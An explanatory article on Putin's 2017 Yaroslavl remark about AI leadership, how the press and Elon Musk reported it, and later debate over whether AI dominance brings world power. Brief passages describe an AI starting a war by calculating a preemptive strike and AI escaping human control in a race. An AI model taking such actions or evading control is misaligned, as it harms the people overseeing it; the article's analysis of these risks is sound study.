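# Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that the leader in AI will rule the world

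## What Putin said on 1 September 2017

On 1 September 2017, Russian president Vladimir Putin spoke about artificial intelligence (AI) to school students in the city of Yaroslavl. He told them that whoever becomes the leader in the field "will become the ruler of the world". He also warned against a monopoly in AI and offered to share Russian know-how with other countries. News agencies reported the remark internationally the same day, and it is now often quoted in writing about the race between states or companies to lead in AI.

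On 1 September 2017, Putin marked Knowledge Day, the ceremonial first day of the Russian school year, with a nationally broadcast "open lesson" for school students titled "Russia Focused on the Future". The lesson was part of Projectoria, an annual careers forum. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported beforehand that the forum would run from 1 to 4 September and bring more than 500 students from all regions to Yaroslavl, chiefly those interested in careers in engineering, science and technology. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin press secretary, told TASS that large companies had already promised the students jobs after college. The employers present included the state corporations for nuclear energy (Rosatom), space (Roscosmos) and defence technology (Rostech), and the internet company Mail.Ru Group.

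The audience outside the hall was far larger, though the figures are rough. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) gave an expected online audience of more than a million schoolchildren, and TASS gave a figure of more than a million students and teachers. After the event, *'Whoever leads in AI will rule the world'*, from the Russian state broadcaster RT's English service, gave a total of over a million and cited the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta for a figure of 16,000 schools. WIRED magazine also gave 16,000, in a passage quoted in CSUN's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race*. Media Education Lab's *Putin Teacher* gives 180,000 schools and cites the RT article. This is almost certainly an error, since RT printed 16,000, and a million viewers across 180,000 schools would average fewer than six per school.

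### What the lesson was for

Putin opened by talking about careers and national competition, and did not mention AI. The students had just watched videos on the Northern Sea Route, nuclear icebreakers, a launch centre for super-heavy rockets, 3D-printing centres and telemedicine. Putin listed the fields they might enter: space, energy, transport, biology, cognitive science, medicine and education. He urged them to choose early, because modern work requires narrow specialisation.

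Putin tied this advice to competition between countries. He said that Russia had lasted more than 1,000 years, but that competition is "always strong and even fierce". Some countries had far larger populations than Russia, and others had much more effective technology and "modern administrative tools". To keep its sovereignty and improve people's lives, he said, Russia had to make "qualitatively new advances", and the students' choice of profession was part of that effort. He specified that he was speaking of competitors, not enemies.

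Just before he spoke about ruling the world, Putin told the same audience that Russia lagged behind some of its rivals in technology, so the remark is hard to read as a boast about Russian strength.

### The passage on AI

RT and GantNews, an American news site, report Putin's comments on AI in the same order. He first called AI the future of all humankind, not only of Russia. He then said it brings "colossal opportunities" and threats that are hard to predict, though neither report has him naming a particular threat. "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere", Putin continued in RT's translation, "will become the ruler of the world." He immediately added that he did not want anyone to monopolise the field.

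Putin followed that warning with a promise that if Russia became a leader in AI, it would share the know-how with the whole world, "the same way we share our nuclear technologies today". The comparison suited the event, where Rosatom was recruiting, but it also limits what the promise can mean. Russia shares civil nuclear technology mainly by building and fuelling power stations abroad under contract. It does not publish its designs for anyone to use, and the customer often depends on Russian supplies for decades. Putin did not specify any terms for AI, but if Russia shared it the same way, other countries would get access while Russia kept much of the control.

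After promising to share, Putin told the students that work on AI had to start right away "if we do not want to be the last in line". This sentence appears in an English report that Venkatesan (2017), in *Russia's President Putin*, reposted on a training company's blog and credited to TASS and Yahoo. RT, GantNews and the Associated Press (AP) all left it out. It ties the AI passage most closely to the opening remarks, because it turns a general claim about AI into a reason for these students to take up the subject.

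According to Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence will be the ruler* (2017), Putin said that drones would fight the wars of the future, and that once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have "no other choice but to surrender". The reasoning seems to be that a side without drones can no longer fight back effectively, so the drone battle decides the war before human armies meet. AP placed this prediction after the AI passage without saying how the two connected, and RT, GantNews and the TASS text do not include it.

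Many readers took the two remarks together as a forecast of autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding each attack, whereas an ordinary military drone has an operator who steers it and decides when it fires. Putin's sentence, as AP reported it, fits either kind, and in the published quotations he did not say that AI would choose the targets. Russia had only operator-controlled drones at the time, as Gregory Allen, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in East-West Digital News' *Putin to Russian students*. But in April 2017 the Russian defence ministry had announced that the army would receive robotic units by 2025 that needed no human operator to fight. The same article linked Putin's remark to these plans and to the entrepreneur Elon Musk's reply, "It begins".

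It is unclear from the news reports what prompted Putin to raise AI or drones, because they print his statements without any question before them. TASS had announced that he would be able to talk with young people in different parts of the country, and RT described him addressing students by satellite link during the 45-minute lesson. RT also reported comments on space, medicine and the human brain, including the use of eye movements to operate equipment. That range of topics suggests that he was responding to students' questions or to projects they showed him.

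### The transcript and the translations

The Kremlin's English transcript, as the newsletter Johnson's Russia List reproduced it, is headed "Opening remarks" and ends when Putin wishes the students well. It does not include the remark or anything else about AI. This is no reason to suspect that someone removed an embarrassing line, since the English text covers only the speech. The Kremlin did sometimes publish such exchanges in full. *Meeting with students from Sirius Educational Centre* (2017), from six weeks earlier, includes questions and answers, and in one answer Putin named AI as a key area of development. AP, RT and TASS all reported the Yaroslavl remark, and Putin has since referred back to it, so its authenticity is not in doubt. The missing part of the transcript would help establish his exact wording and what he was answering.

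The best-attested part of the Russian wording is the phrase "властелин мира" (*vlastelin mira*). *Путин пересмотрел свои слова о «властелине мира» в сфере ИИ* (2026), a report by the business news outlet RBC that he had revised those words, puts the phrase in quotation marks as Putin's own. Quotewise's *Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler* gives a full sentence, "Тот, кто станет лидером в этой сфере, станет властелином мира", but names no source for it, and someone may have translated it back from English. *Vlastelin* is an elevated word for a lord or master, also used in the Russian title of *The Lord of the Rings*. Sputnik's *'Hello, Vladimir Vladimirovich!'* (2017), from another Russian state outlet, used "the Lord of the World" in keeping with that sense. "Ruler" is accurate enough but plainer. The Russian phrase sounds like something from a storybook, which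 counts a little against reading it as a precise claim about political control.

| Report | The remark | The warning against monopoly | The offer to share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Associated Press | "the one who becomes the leader" will be "the ruler of the world" | "strongly undesirable" if "someone" wins one | Russia is ready to share; no condition and no nuclear comparison |
| RT | "whoever becomes the leader" will become "the ruler of the world" | Putin would not like anyone to "monopolize" the field | If Russia leads, as with nuclear technologies |
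| GantNews | Same wording as RT | Better to keep any "pair of hands" from getting one | If Russia leads, as with "atomic and nuclear technology" |
| TASS text in Venkatesan | "the industry leader will rule the world" | Better to keep "any particular country" from getting one | If Russia leads, as with nuclear technologies |

Most of the differences are harmless, such as whether the opportunities are "colossal" or "huge", or whether the leader "will be" or "will become" the ruler. AP's summary of the offer is more misleading because it drops the condition that Russia must first take the lead, which makes a hypothetical promise look like a standing one.

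The journalists' own paraphrases did more to change the sense. AP's story opened with a reference to whoever "reaches a breakthrough" in AI, and RT's with one to whoever masters it "first". In the quotation, Putin speaks only of becoming the leader. A breakthrough suggests a single finishing line, after which the winner holds power for good, whereas a country or company can gain leadership slowly, share it in part and lose it again. The opening lines therefore made the remark sound more like a winner-takes-all race than Putin's quoted words support.

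AIwire's *Putin* (2017) wrongly set the meeting in Moscow, probably because Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) carried a Moscow dateline and mentioned only "a meeting with students".

### Who "whoever" is, and what kind of claim it was

The Russian phrase *tot, kto* means "whoever" or "the one who" and can refer to a person, a company or a state. Reporters interpreted it differently. GantNews and the TASS text wrote of "the country" that leads. Fox Business' *Russia's Putin* added that the leading country would also become the "leader in military might", although the quotation printed just below says only "the one who" and doesn't mention the military. AIwire guessed that Putin meant a company, a country or a region such as the European Union.

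The "leader" in Putin's remark is most naturally read as a state. The opening remarks had been about competition between countries, the next "leader" he mentioned was "we", meaning Russia, and the comparison was with nuclear technology, which states control closely. In 2026 Putin recalled that he had said it "10 years ago" and was himself talking about countries, according to Infox.ru's *Страна-лидер в ИИ станет властелином миро — Путин* (2026). A post on the blogs of the London School of Economics (LSE) offers a gentler reading, in which Putin meant new leaders in business and society with the power to drive change across industry, and the press heard a contest between nations because of who was speaking. The grammar allows this reading, but the sentences around the remark make it unlikely to be the whole meaning.

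Still, the warning against monopoly does not necessarily apply only to countries. The words "someone" and "pair of hands" in the other translations would also cover a private company that held the best AI. Only the TASS text limits the danger to a country. A reader who had only that version would conclude that Putin worried about rival governments but not rival firms, which the other translations don't support.

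The remark is phrased as a forecast that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, read it roughly this way, as a declaration that control of AI would be crucial to global power. AP wrote that Putin "warned", and the surrounding sentences support that verb, because the one before the remark concerns unpredictable threats and the one after calls a monopoly undesirable. By 2019 Putin had combined the ideas of monopoly and rule, telling an audience that anyone with a monopoly in AI would "rule the world", as TASS reported.

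Putin also expressed ambition for Russia, but it was more modest than the headlines implied. He asked the students to make sure Russia did not come last. He spoke of Russian leadership only conditionally, and did not say that Russia meant to rule the world.

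## The first reactions, September 2017

The remark reached English-language readers at the end of a summer in which governments and technology executives were already arguing about AI and national power. Most early coverage linked the remark to one of those arguments, and a series of posts by Elon Musk on 4 September prompted a second round of headlines about it.

### The summer before the remark

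Six weeks before Putin spoke, China, which had a much larger economy than Russia, had already made leadership in AI an official goal. Its cabinet, the State Council, released a national AI plan on 20 July 2017. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the Chinese government calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and sets three deadlines. China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The planners also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and they admitted that China still lagged behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

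On 20 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies in 26 countries, including Musk, published an open letter about autonomous weapons. They addressed it to the states that belong to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans inhumane weapons. Those states had agreed to set up a group of experts on autonomous weapons, but cancelled its first meeting, due on 21 August, because a few of them had not paid their contributions. Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) urged governments to "prevent an arms race in these weapons" and predicted wars fought "at timescales faster than humans can comprehend". The signatories included the founders of two Chinese companies and two Russian ones, NaviRobot and Promobot.

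News reports often described the letter as a call for a ban. That word comes from the press release, *Killer robots* (2017), issued by UNSW, the Australian university where the letter's organiser, Toby Walsh, taught. In the letter, the founders asked states only "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers", and Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was more cautious than the release.

Musk had also been quarrelling with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook. In July he told a meeting of US state governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation, and he called for regulation. In a live broadcast on 23 July, Zuckerberg called people who feared AI "pretty irresponsible". Two days later Musk replied that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited" (Samuelson, 2017, *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg’s Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*). The two men argued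 about whether AI endangered humanity at all and did not discuss which country led in it, but Fox Business recalled the quarrel in its report on Putin's remark.

### From the news agencies to Musk

The Associated Press and RT reported the remark on Friday 1 September. Musk came across it the following Monday through the American technology site The Verge. The site's article, *Putin says the nation that leads in AI*, combined quotations from RT and AP. It described China and the US, "not Russia", as the frontrunners and said both were researching drone swarms and other military uses of AI. It also mentioned China's 2030 target and the founders' letter. The headline changed Putin's "whoever" to "the nation", so the version Musk responded to was already explicitly about countries.

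The Irish News (2017) reproduced Musk's posts. The first linked to the article with the words "It begins …". He then named "China, Russia, soon all countries w strong computer science" and said that, in his opinion, competition between nations for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". When another user replied that an automated third world war would be a worry, Musk answered that one of the AIs, rather than national leaders, might start it if it decided that a preemptive strike was the "most probable path to victory". By 5:40 a.m. US Eastern time, The Verge had added his reaction to its article.

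In further replies to other users, Musk wrote that governments "don't need to follow normal laws" and would take AI from the companies that developed it "at gunpoint, if necessary". Several users raised North Korea, which was testing nuclear weapons at the time, as 23ABC's *Elon Musk predicts World War III* noted. Musk thought North Korea should be low on the list of threats to civilisation because it "has no entangling alliances" that would split the world into warring sides. He added that a nuclear launch would be suicide for the country's leadership, since South Korea, the US and China would invade at once. Futurism (2017) printed the same replies in a different order, so their sequence is uncertain.

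Several reports overstated Musk's prediction. He had called competition between states for the lead in AI the "most likely cause" of a third world war, which someone can believe while thinking such a war improbable. The Moscow Times reported him as saying that competition for AI would likely trigger World War III. Gajanan (2017), *Elon Musk Believes This Will Be the Most Likely Cause*, and the headline of The Next Web's *Elon Musk says AI ‘most likely cause’ of World War III* (2017) gave the cause as AI itself rather than the competition.

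### Two ways to start a war

Musk's posts contain two accounts of how a war might begin. In one, rival states fight because neither can accept the other's lead in AI. He did not set out the steps, but governments would at least have to believe that a lead in AI brings decisive power, that a country that falls behind cannot catch up or protect itself by other means, and that fighting now would go better than living with a stronger rival later. His reply about North Korea helps explain how such a war could spread, since he thought alliances turn a conflict into a world war, and the countries ahead in AI have many allies.

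Putin's words support the first of these assumptions and little else. By saying that the leader in AI will rule the world, he gave his rivals a reason to think that he would not tolerate their lead, and his own generals a reason to fear it. But he did not say that a lead would be permanent or that any country should fight over one. He told the students that he was talking about competitors, not enemies. His drone prediction concerned how future wars would end, not why they would start. His offer to share Russian know-how would lower the stakes if other governments believed it, though few had reason to. Musk's point about seizing AI at gunpoint goes beyond anything Putin said. Because private companies held much of the best AI, it explains how a contest between companies could turn into one between states.

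In Musk's other account, an AI starts the war because it calculates that striking first gives the best odds of victory. This would require a state to give the AI control over weapons, or so much influence over the decision to strike that the humans in charge merely approve its advice. The AI would also need to have victory as its goal and face no effective human veto. Gajanan compared this to *WarGames*, the 1983 film in which a military computer nearly sets off a nuclear war. A program that compares the odds of winning under different plans would be enough for this scenario, and it would not need to be conscious, although the Irish News wrote of "sentient machines".

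Putin's published words do not support this account. He mentioned threats that are hard to predict but named none, and in the drone war he described, the losing side still decides to surrender. The Next Web objected that AI was nowhere near able to make such decisions in 2017, and that people would presumably build in some failsafe. The first objection was fair for 2017, but it would no longer apply if AI became capable enough. The failsafe is harder to count on, because rivalry between states gives each a motive to weaken it. If wars are fought faster than humans can follow, as the founders had warned two weeks earlier, a country that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. This rivalry links Musk's two accounts, although he did not connect them himself.

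### The first commentators

The most sympathetic early response was Gregory Allen's commentary for CNN, published on 5 September. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) republished the opening under the headline *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), which continued "Whoever masters AI will run the world". Allen (2017) argued that AI would change military technology as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had, that security officials in the US and China increasingly shared Putin's view, and that Musk was correct to say that countries were pursuing AI superiority and that this brought new risks. His argument was narrower than the headline, since he did not try to show that the leader in AI would rule the world.

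Most of the commentary was about Russia. Allen thought it unlikely to produce the breakthroughs, because the American and Chinese technology industries were larger and growing faster, but he expected it to lead in using AI ruthlessly. His precedent was the internet, since Russia had never led in that technology but had still built a force of hackers who knocked out part of Ukraine's power grid and interfered in the 2016 US election. He also cited an approved plan for remote-controlled and AI-controlled machines to make up 30% of Russia's combat power by 2030. In comments for Axios' *Russia, AI, and the future of war*, he added that AI would automate computer break-ins that then took scores of skilled people, and that anyone would be able to buy the software on the black market.

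This argument is in tension with the headline. If Russia could do great damage with AI that others had invented, and criminals could buy the same tools, then leading in AI matters less than Putin's remark implies. Allen made a good case that AI would be dangerous in Russian hands, but that is a different claim from the one about ruling the world.

Leonid Bershidsky, a Bloomberg columnist, took Russian ability more seriously in *Elon Musk warns battle for AI supremacy will spark Third World War* (Bershidsky, 2017). He answered Musk's "It begins" by pointing out that Russia had been working on AI for some time, but had drawn little notice abroad because its companies were bad at selling what they made. Russia ranked fourth in the world by number of users of Kaggle, an online platform for AI practitioners, which shows a large pool of trained people but is weak evidence of leading research. His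 evidence for military projects, such as drones and missiles equipped with AI, came from state-sponsored media, which he conceded might be exaggerating. He thought a ban on robotic weapons would probably be unworkable because inspectors would struggle to tell autonomous weapons from conventional ones, which can look just the same. The Independent, which ran the column, added a subheading attributing to Musk the claim that Russia's superiority in robotics is a major cause for concern. Musk's posts that day contain no such claim, and Bershidsky's column does not argue for Russian superiority either.

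In *A Sputnik Moment for Artificial Intelligence Geopolitics* (2017), Kyle Evanoff and Megan Roberts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called for international rules on AI. They also called for joint work on health and the environment, where governments could cooperate more easily than on weapons. They doubted that President Trump would lead such an effort, because he distrusted multilateral commitments and the US would be tempted to lock in its early lead in autonomous weapons. They looked to Congress instead.

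Their title refers to Sputnik, the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the US into spending heavily on science and space. The comparison conveys the urgency they wanted but undermines their wish for cooperation, because the US responded to Sputnik by racing. Sputnik was also a working satellite, while Putin had shown no new technology and had just told students that Russia was behind.

### What the headlines kept

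David Meyer published the plainest correction in Fortune, on the same morning as Musk's posts. He wrote that some "more excitable outlets" had reported Putin as saying that Russia would use AI to take over the world, and "that's not quite what he said". Meyer cited Putin's warning against monopoly and his promise to share. He also likened the warning to a fear held by Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the first AI to surpass human intelligence might improve so fast that it left every competing project behind. The resemblance is limited, because Putin objected to one party holding all the power but did not mention superhuman AI or a sudden leap in the published quotations.

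Meyer did not name the outlets, but some of the coverage suggests which ones he may have meant. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, ran the story as *Russia Sees Artificial Intelligence as Key to World Domination* (2017), which turns a forecast about whoever leads in AI into a Russian strategy. WIRED joked about "tips on planetary domination" in the passage that CSUN quoted. Engadget, in *Putin says the country that perfects AI* (2017), took the remark to mean that Russia "fully intends to be a frontrunner", although Putin had spoken of Russian leadership only as a possibility. None of these headlines mentioned the monopoly or the offer to share, and neither did The Verge's or Meyer's.

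The articles underneath varied more. The table shows which of Putin's other statements each writer passed on.

| Article | Warning against monopoly | Offer to share | Drone prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Verge | Yes, in the last paragraph | Yes, in the last paragraph | Yes |
| Meyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Moscow Times | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evanoff and Roberts | Yes | No | Yes, but with an "autonomous combatant" |
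| Futurism | Yes | No | No |
| The Next Web | No | Yes, with mockery | No |
| Allen | No | No | No |
| Gajanan | No | No | No |
| 23ABC | No | No | No |

Axios wrote that Putin's more reassuring words "were lost in the din" and attributed this to his recent history of unsettling the West. That is somewhat overstated, since readers who finished The Verge's article would have seen them. Writers mostly dropped the reassuring words once coverage turned to Musk, because explaining his posts required only the sentence about ruling the world. The Moscow Times, however, reported Musk's reaction and still printed all three statements, along with Putin's advice to start work at once.

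Putin spoke only of drones, which can have human operators. Evanoff and Roberts used the phrase "autonomous combatant" and had the losing side surrender after its last autonomous machine was gone, so they attributed to him a prediction about the weapons that the founders had written to the UN about.

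## The dispute over whether AI leadership brings world power, 2018 to 2026

By the spring of 2018, the remark had spread from news reports to policy papers and academic articles, usually to introduce AI as a source of national power. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a briefing for members of the US Congress, included it in the opening paragraph, just after China's plan to lead in AI by 2030. The briefing presented the remark as an announcement of "Russia's intent to pursue AI technologies", which is not quite what Putin had said. The 2019 update kept that sentence.

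A few weeks after the first briefing, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, opened *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) with a longer quotation that included Putin's words about opportunities and unpredictable threats. He took the remark, and similar statements by Musk and former Google head Eric Schmidt, as a sign of how many people expected AI to reshape world politics, and then asked whether they were right. GZERO Media's *Whoever becomes the leader*, also from 2018, added that Putin probably knew he would not be that leader.

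Writers were still citing the remark in 2026. In June, Emanuel Prodan, a US Air Force officer, wrote in Small Wars Journal's *The Code War* (2026) that Putin "may well be proven right". In July, TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* printed the remark under the heading "AI prescience" but noted that no single country could yet dominate. Neither piece mentioned Putin's warning against monopoly or his offer to share.

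Putin gave no reasons for his claim, so its defenders have had to supply them. In 2017 the US already had the most powerful armed forces in the world but could not dictate terms to Russia or China, mainly because both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. If the remark is literally true, leadership in AI must give a country much more power than the US had then. Writers have suggested that it could do so through military superiority, economic weight, or what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world.

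### Military superiority

AI could bring military dominance only if it made a country's forces much better, rivals could not copy the improvement in time, and the advantage held even against nuclear weapons.

Horowitz doubted that the improvements would stay limited to one country. He compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, an "enabler" with uses across the economy, rather than to a missile or a submarine. Companies have commercial reasons to develop such a technology and to copy one another, so it spreads faster than technologies only armed forces want, such as stealth aircraft. Training an advanced system takes expensive hardware, but running it takes much less, and software is easy to copy.

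A country can also own a technology without using it well. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, with the world's best battleship fleet, at first wanted planes mainly as spotters for its battleships. The US and Japanese navies treated carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval war. Similarly, the country with the best AI could lose its advantage to one that reorganised its forces sooner.

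Horowitz also gave the argument against his own view. Some of the most valuable military programs, such as one that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian equivalent for others to copy. If most countries also could not afford the computing power to train them, the first country to build them could stay ahead. But he expected this to concentrate competition among the US, China and Russia, which would still leave no single ruler. His article is partly dated because it covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. A general model could improve many weapons at once, which would make a lead more valuable, but the model would not necessarily be harder to copy.

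Even a state with a lasting military lead has to overcome nuclear deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) described two levels of superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals by non-nuclear means, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed their critical infrastructure, but they could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could prevent that retaliation too, and only such a state would come close to ruling the world. To reach this level, it might use AI to track every nuclear submarine, find mobile missile launchers, or shoot down whatever missiles its rivals had left.

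The law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson pointed out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not networked, so even very advanced AI would struggle to disable them. This argument works well for hacking but less well for better sensors, which could find a submarine whether or not it was networked. Still, an attacker would need almost complete success, since a few surviving warheads could destroy its largest cities. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) leaves open whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most mental work, would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. In the second case, the leader in AI would face more enemies able to hurt it.

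### Economic weight

Economic dominance would take longer, but it has a better historical precedent. The argument holds only if AI greatly raises productivity, the leading country keeps an outsized share of the gains, and that country can turn wealth into control over others.

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) described something like this happening in the industrial revolution. In 1790 Europe and India each produced about a quarter of the world's manufactured goods and China about a third. By 1900 Europe's share was 62 percent, China's 6 percent and India's less than 2 percent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. Countries that were slow to industrialise fell behind within Europe too. Between 1830 and 1890 output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7 percent in Russia.

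Judging by those figures, the industrial leaders came close to ruling the world. But it took them more than a century, and they were rival states. Britain, which industrialised first, never ruled Germany, and the industrial leaders went to war with one another in 1914.

Hendrycks and colleagues gave a reason why AI might concentrate wealth more than steam power did. If AI agents can do the work of skilled employees, a country can in effect buy labour by buying chips. Its economic power would then depend less on the size of its population and more on how capable its AI was and how many chips it had to run it on. Arbel and Tokson were less sure that the leader would keep the profits, because people gain little from using the same AI model as everyone else and can switch to a cheaper one, and because the leading laboratories often overtake one another. They conceded that a company might still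 find a lasting advantage in cost or capability.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity gives the advantage to the country that spreads it through its economy fastest, which is not necessarily the country that invents it. He therefore thinks political leaders are concentrating on the wrong thing. If he is right, a few brilliant laboratories would matter less than whether ordinary factories and offices used AI well. Ding made the argument in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* and discussed it in an interview with The Wire China.

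Invention and adoption may be harder to separate for AI than they were for electricity. If AI agents do much of the work, the supply of chips limits how much AI any economy can use, and the country with the best models may also have the most chips. Ding's argument is also compatible with part of Putin's remark, because the leader "in this sphere" could be the country that uses AI best rather than the one that invents it. This reading makes the remark more plausible but much less dramatic, since a lead in adoption would probably build up over decades and give rivals time to respond.

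### A decisive strategic advantage

Some strategists expect a much faster change, because AI could speed up AI research. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* questions the belief that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a belief it describes as the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that such a lead might arise from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI does AI research entirely by itself instead of helping people do it, as it does already. They imagined 10,000 copies of an AI, each working at 100 times human speed, which together would do roughly the work of a million researchers. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into one year. If the process kept accelerating, it might produce superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. Its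 owner could use it to speed up every kind of military invention.

The effect of a lead depends heavily on how fast AI is improving. Suppose two countries follow the same path, the capability of their AI doubles every *d* months, and one country is *L* months ahead. Its AI is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival's. With invented numbers, a six-month lead gives a ratio of 2^0.5, or about 1.4, if capability doubles every 12 months, and 2^3, or 8, if it doubles every 2 months.

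| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 | 64 |

If the doubling time stays constant and the follower stays *L* months behind, the leader remains the same number of times stronger. This ratio grows if the leader speeds up before the follower does, and shrinks if progress slows. Arbel and Tokson expected a slowdown, because technologies usually bring diminishing returns and because AI needs chips, factories and electricity that software cannot produce. In that case, a follower whose own AI began to improve itself would soon catch up.

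An eightfold lead in AI capability does not make a country eight times as powerful. The figure depends on the test used, and a country that is eight times better at designing drones does not automatically build eight times as many. It still needs factories, trained troops and allies. But a small lead can sometimes be decisive, as when one side finds a flaw in the other's software first. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* notes that analysts could at least count the battleships or missiles in earlier arms races, though those counts did not show whether a country could use the weapons effectively. Analysts have no comparable measure for AI.

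Hendrycks and colleagues expected rivals to try to stop any country that was close to building superintelligence. If that country controlled it, every other country would be at its mercy, and if it lost control, all of them would be in danger. Rivals could begin with spying, then bribe insiders or hack the computers to spoil the training, then openly attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues called this standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Burying the data centres would not solve the problem, since construction could take three to five times as long and rivals could sabotage the site in the meantime.

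Whether this deterrent would work depends on how much warning rivals get. The faster AI improves itself, the less time they have, and the crucial step might be a software change that satellites can't see. The leader might also respond to sabotage with war. But if rivals reason this way at all, a country that seemed about to win would become a target before it could rule.

### Losing control of the winner

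The arguments so far assume that the country with the most powerful AI controls it. An essay in Time challenged this, suggesting that the winner of an AI race "may be advanced AI itself" and that a country could therefore lose by hurrying. Hendrycks and colleagues judged that, even with the best existing safeguards, people who started a recursion at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

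They compared this with the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bomb. When its scientists worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. Leaders who fear losing to a rival might accept a risk of more than ten percent that AI escapes human control. They could also gradually give up control by letting AI make more and more military decisions because human commanders are too slow. Prodan warned of this danger at the end of his article, writing that without regulation, whoever wins the race will rule the world, but "there just might not be much left to rule".

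Supporters of racing answer that a careful country that slows down may lose the lead to a careless one. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting AI to do what people intend. He could be right if a pause added little safety and rivals did not pause. This is a reason to fear coming second, but it does not show that the leading country could rule. If nobody knew how to control the AI, that country might only lose control of it before others lost control of theirs.

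### The argument over the word "race"

Other critics objected to describing AI as a race at all. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written within three months of the remark, Cambridge researchers Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned that both race talk and an actual race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They granted that the talk reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had declared its ambition to lead.

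Scharre objected more narrowly to the phrase "arms race". Under the definition he used, countries in an arms race increase their military spending by more than 10 percent a year, compared with a normal rate of 4 to 5 percent. One estimate put US defence spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. He found no sign of an arms race in that figure. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put the share at roughly 1 percent and described an "adoption competition" instead.

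He still thought the competition dangerous. Armed forces that believe they are racing may field systems before testing them properly, as the US did with the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Describing AI development as a race may also help to create one. Arbel and Tokson argued that each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more, and the Cambridge essays covered in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* give a similar warning. Talk of a race also has commercial uses. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China, and names Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*,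 as one of the idea's champions.

The usual reply is that the competition is real whatever people call it. HSToday's *China-U.S. Competition on A.I* summarises an essay by Justin Sherman, who rejected the term "arms race" because it makes the competition sound too much like winner-takes-all, but still expected AI to strengthen states economically and militarily. An expert quoted by ArcaMax agreed that "the competition itself is real", but wanted people to judge policies such as overriding state AI laws on their own merits.

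Putin did not call AI a race in the published quotations, so dropping the word does not refute him. The critics' argument that AI has no single finish line is more damaging to his claim. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 compared AI to the space race, which ended with a landing on the Moon, but *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay reposted on QOSHE, rejected the idea that AI has one such endpoint and one victor. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) adds that victories in earlier technology races have not lasted long or meant much. A country that has to keep winning to stay ahead has only weak control over other countries. Even the administration's plan, which contains a "whoever" sentence much like Putin's, promised the leader only broad economic and military benefits and the power to set global AI standards.

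### The American lead over China

The only serious candidates for leadership are the US and China. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes their competition as a test of whole economic and political systems, and no longer mainly of who has the better model or more computing power.

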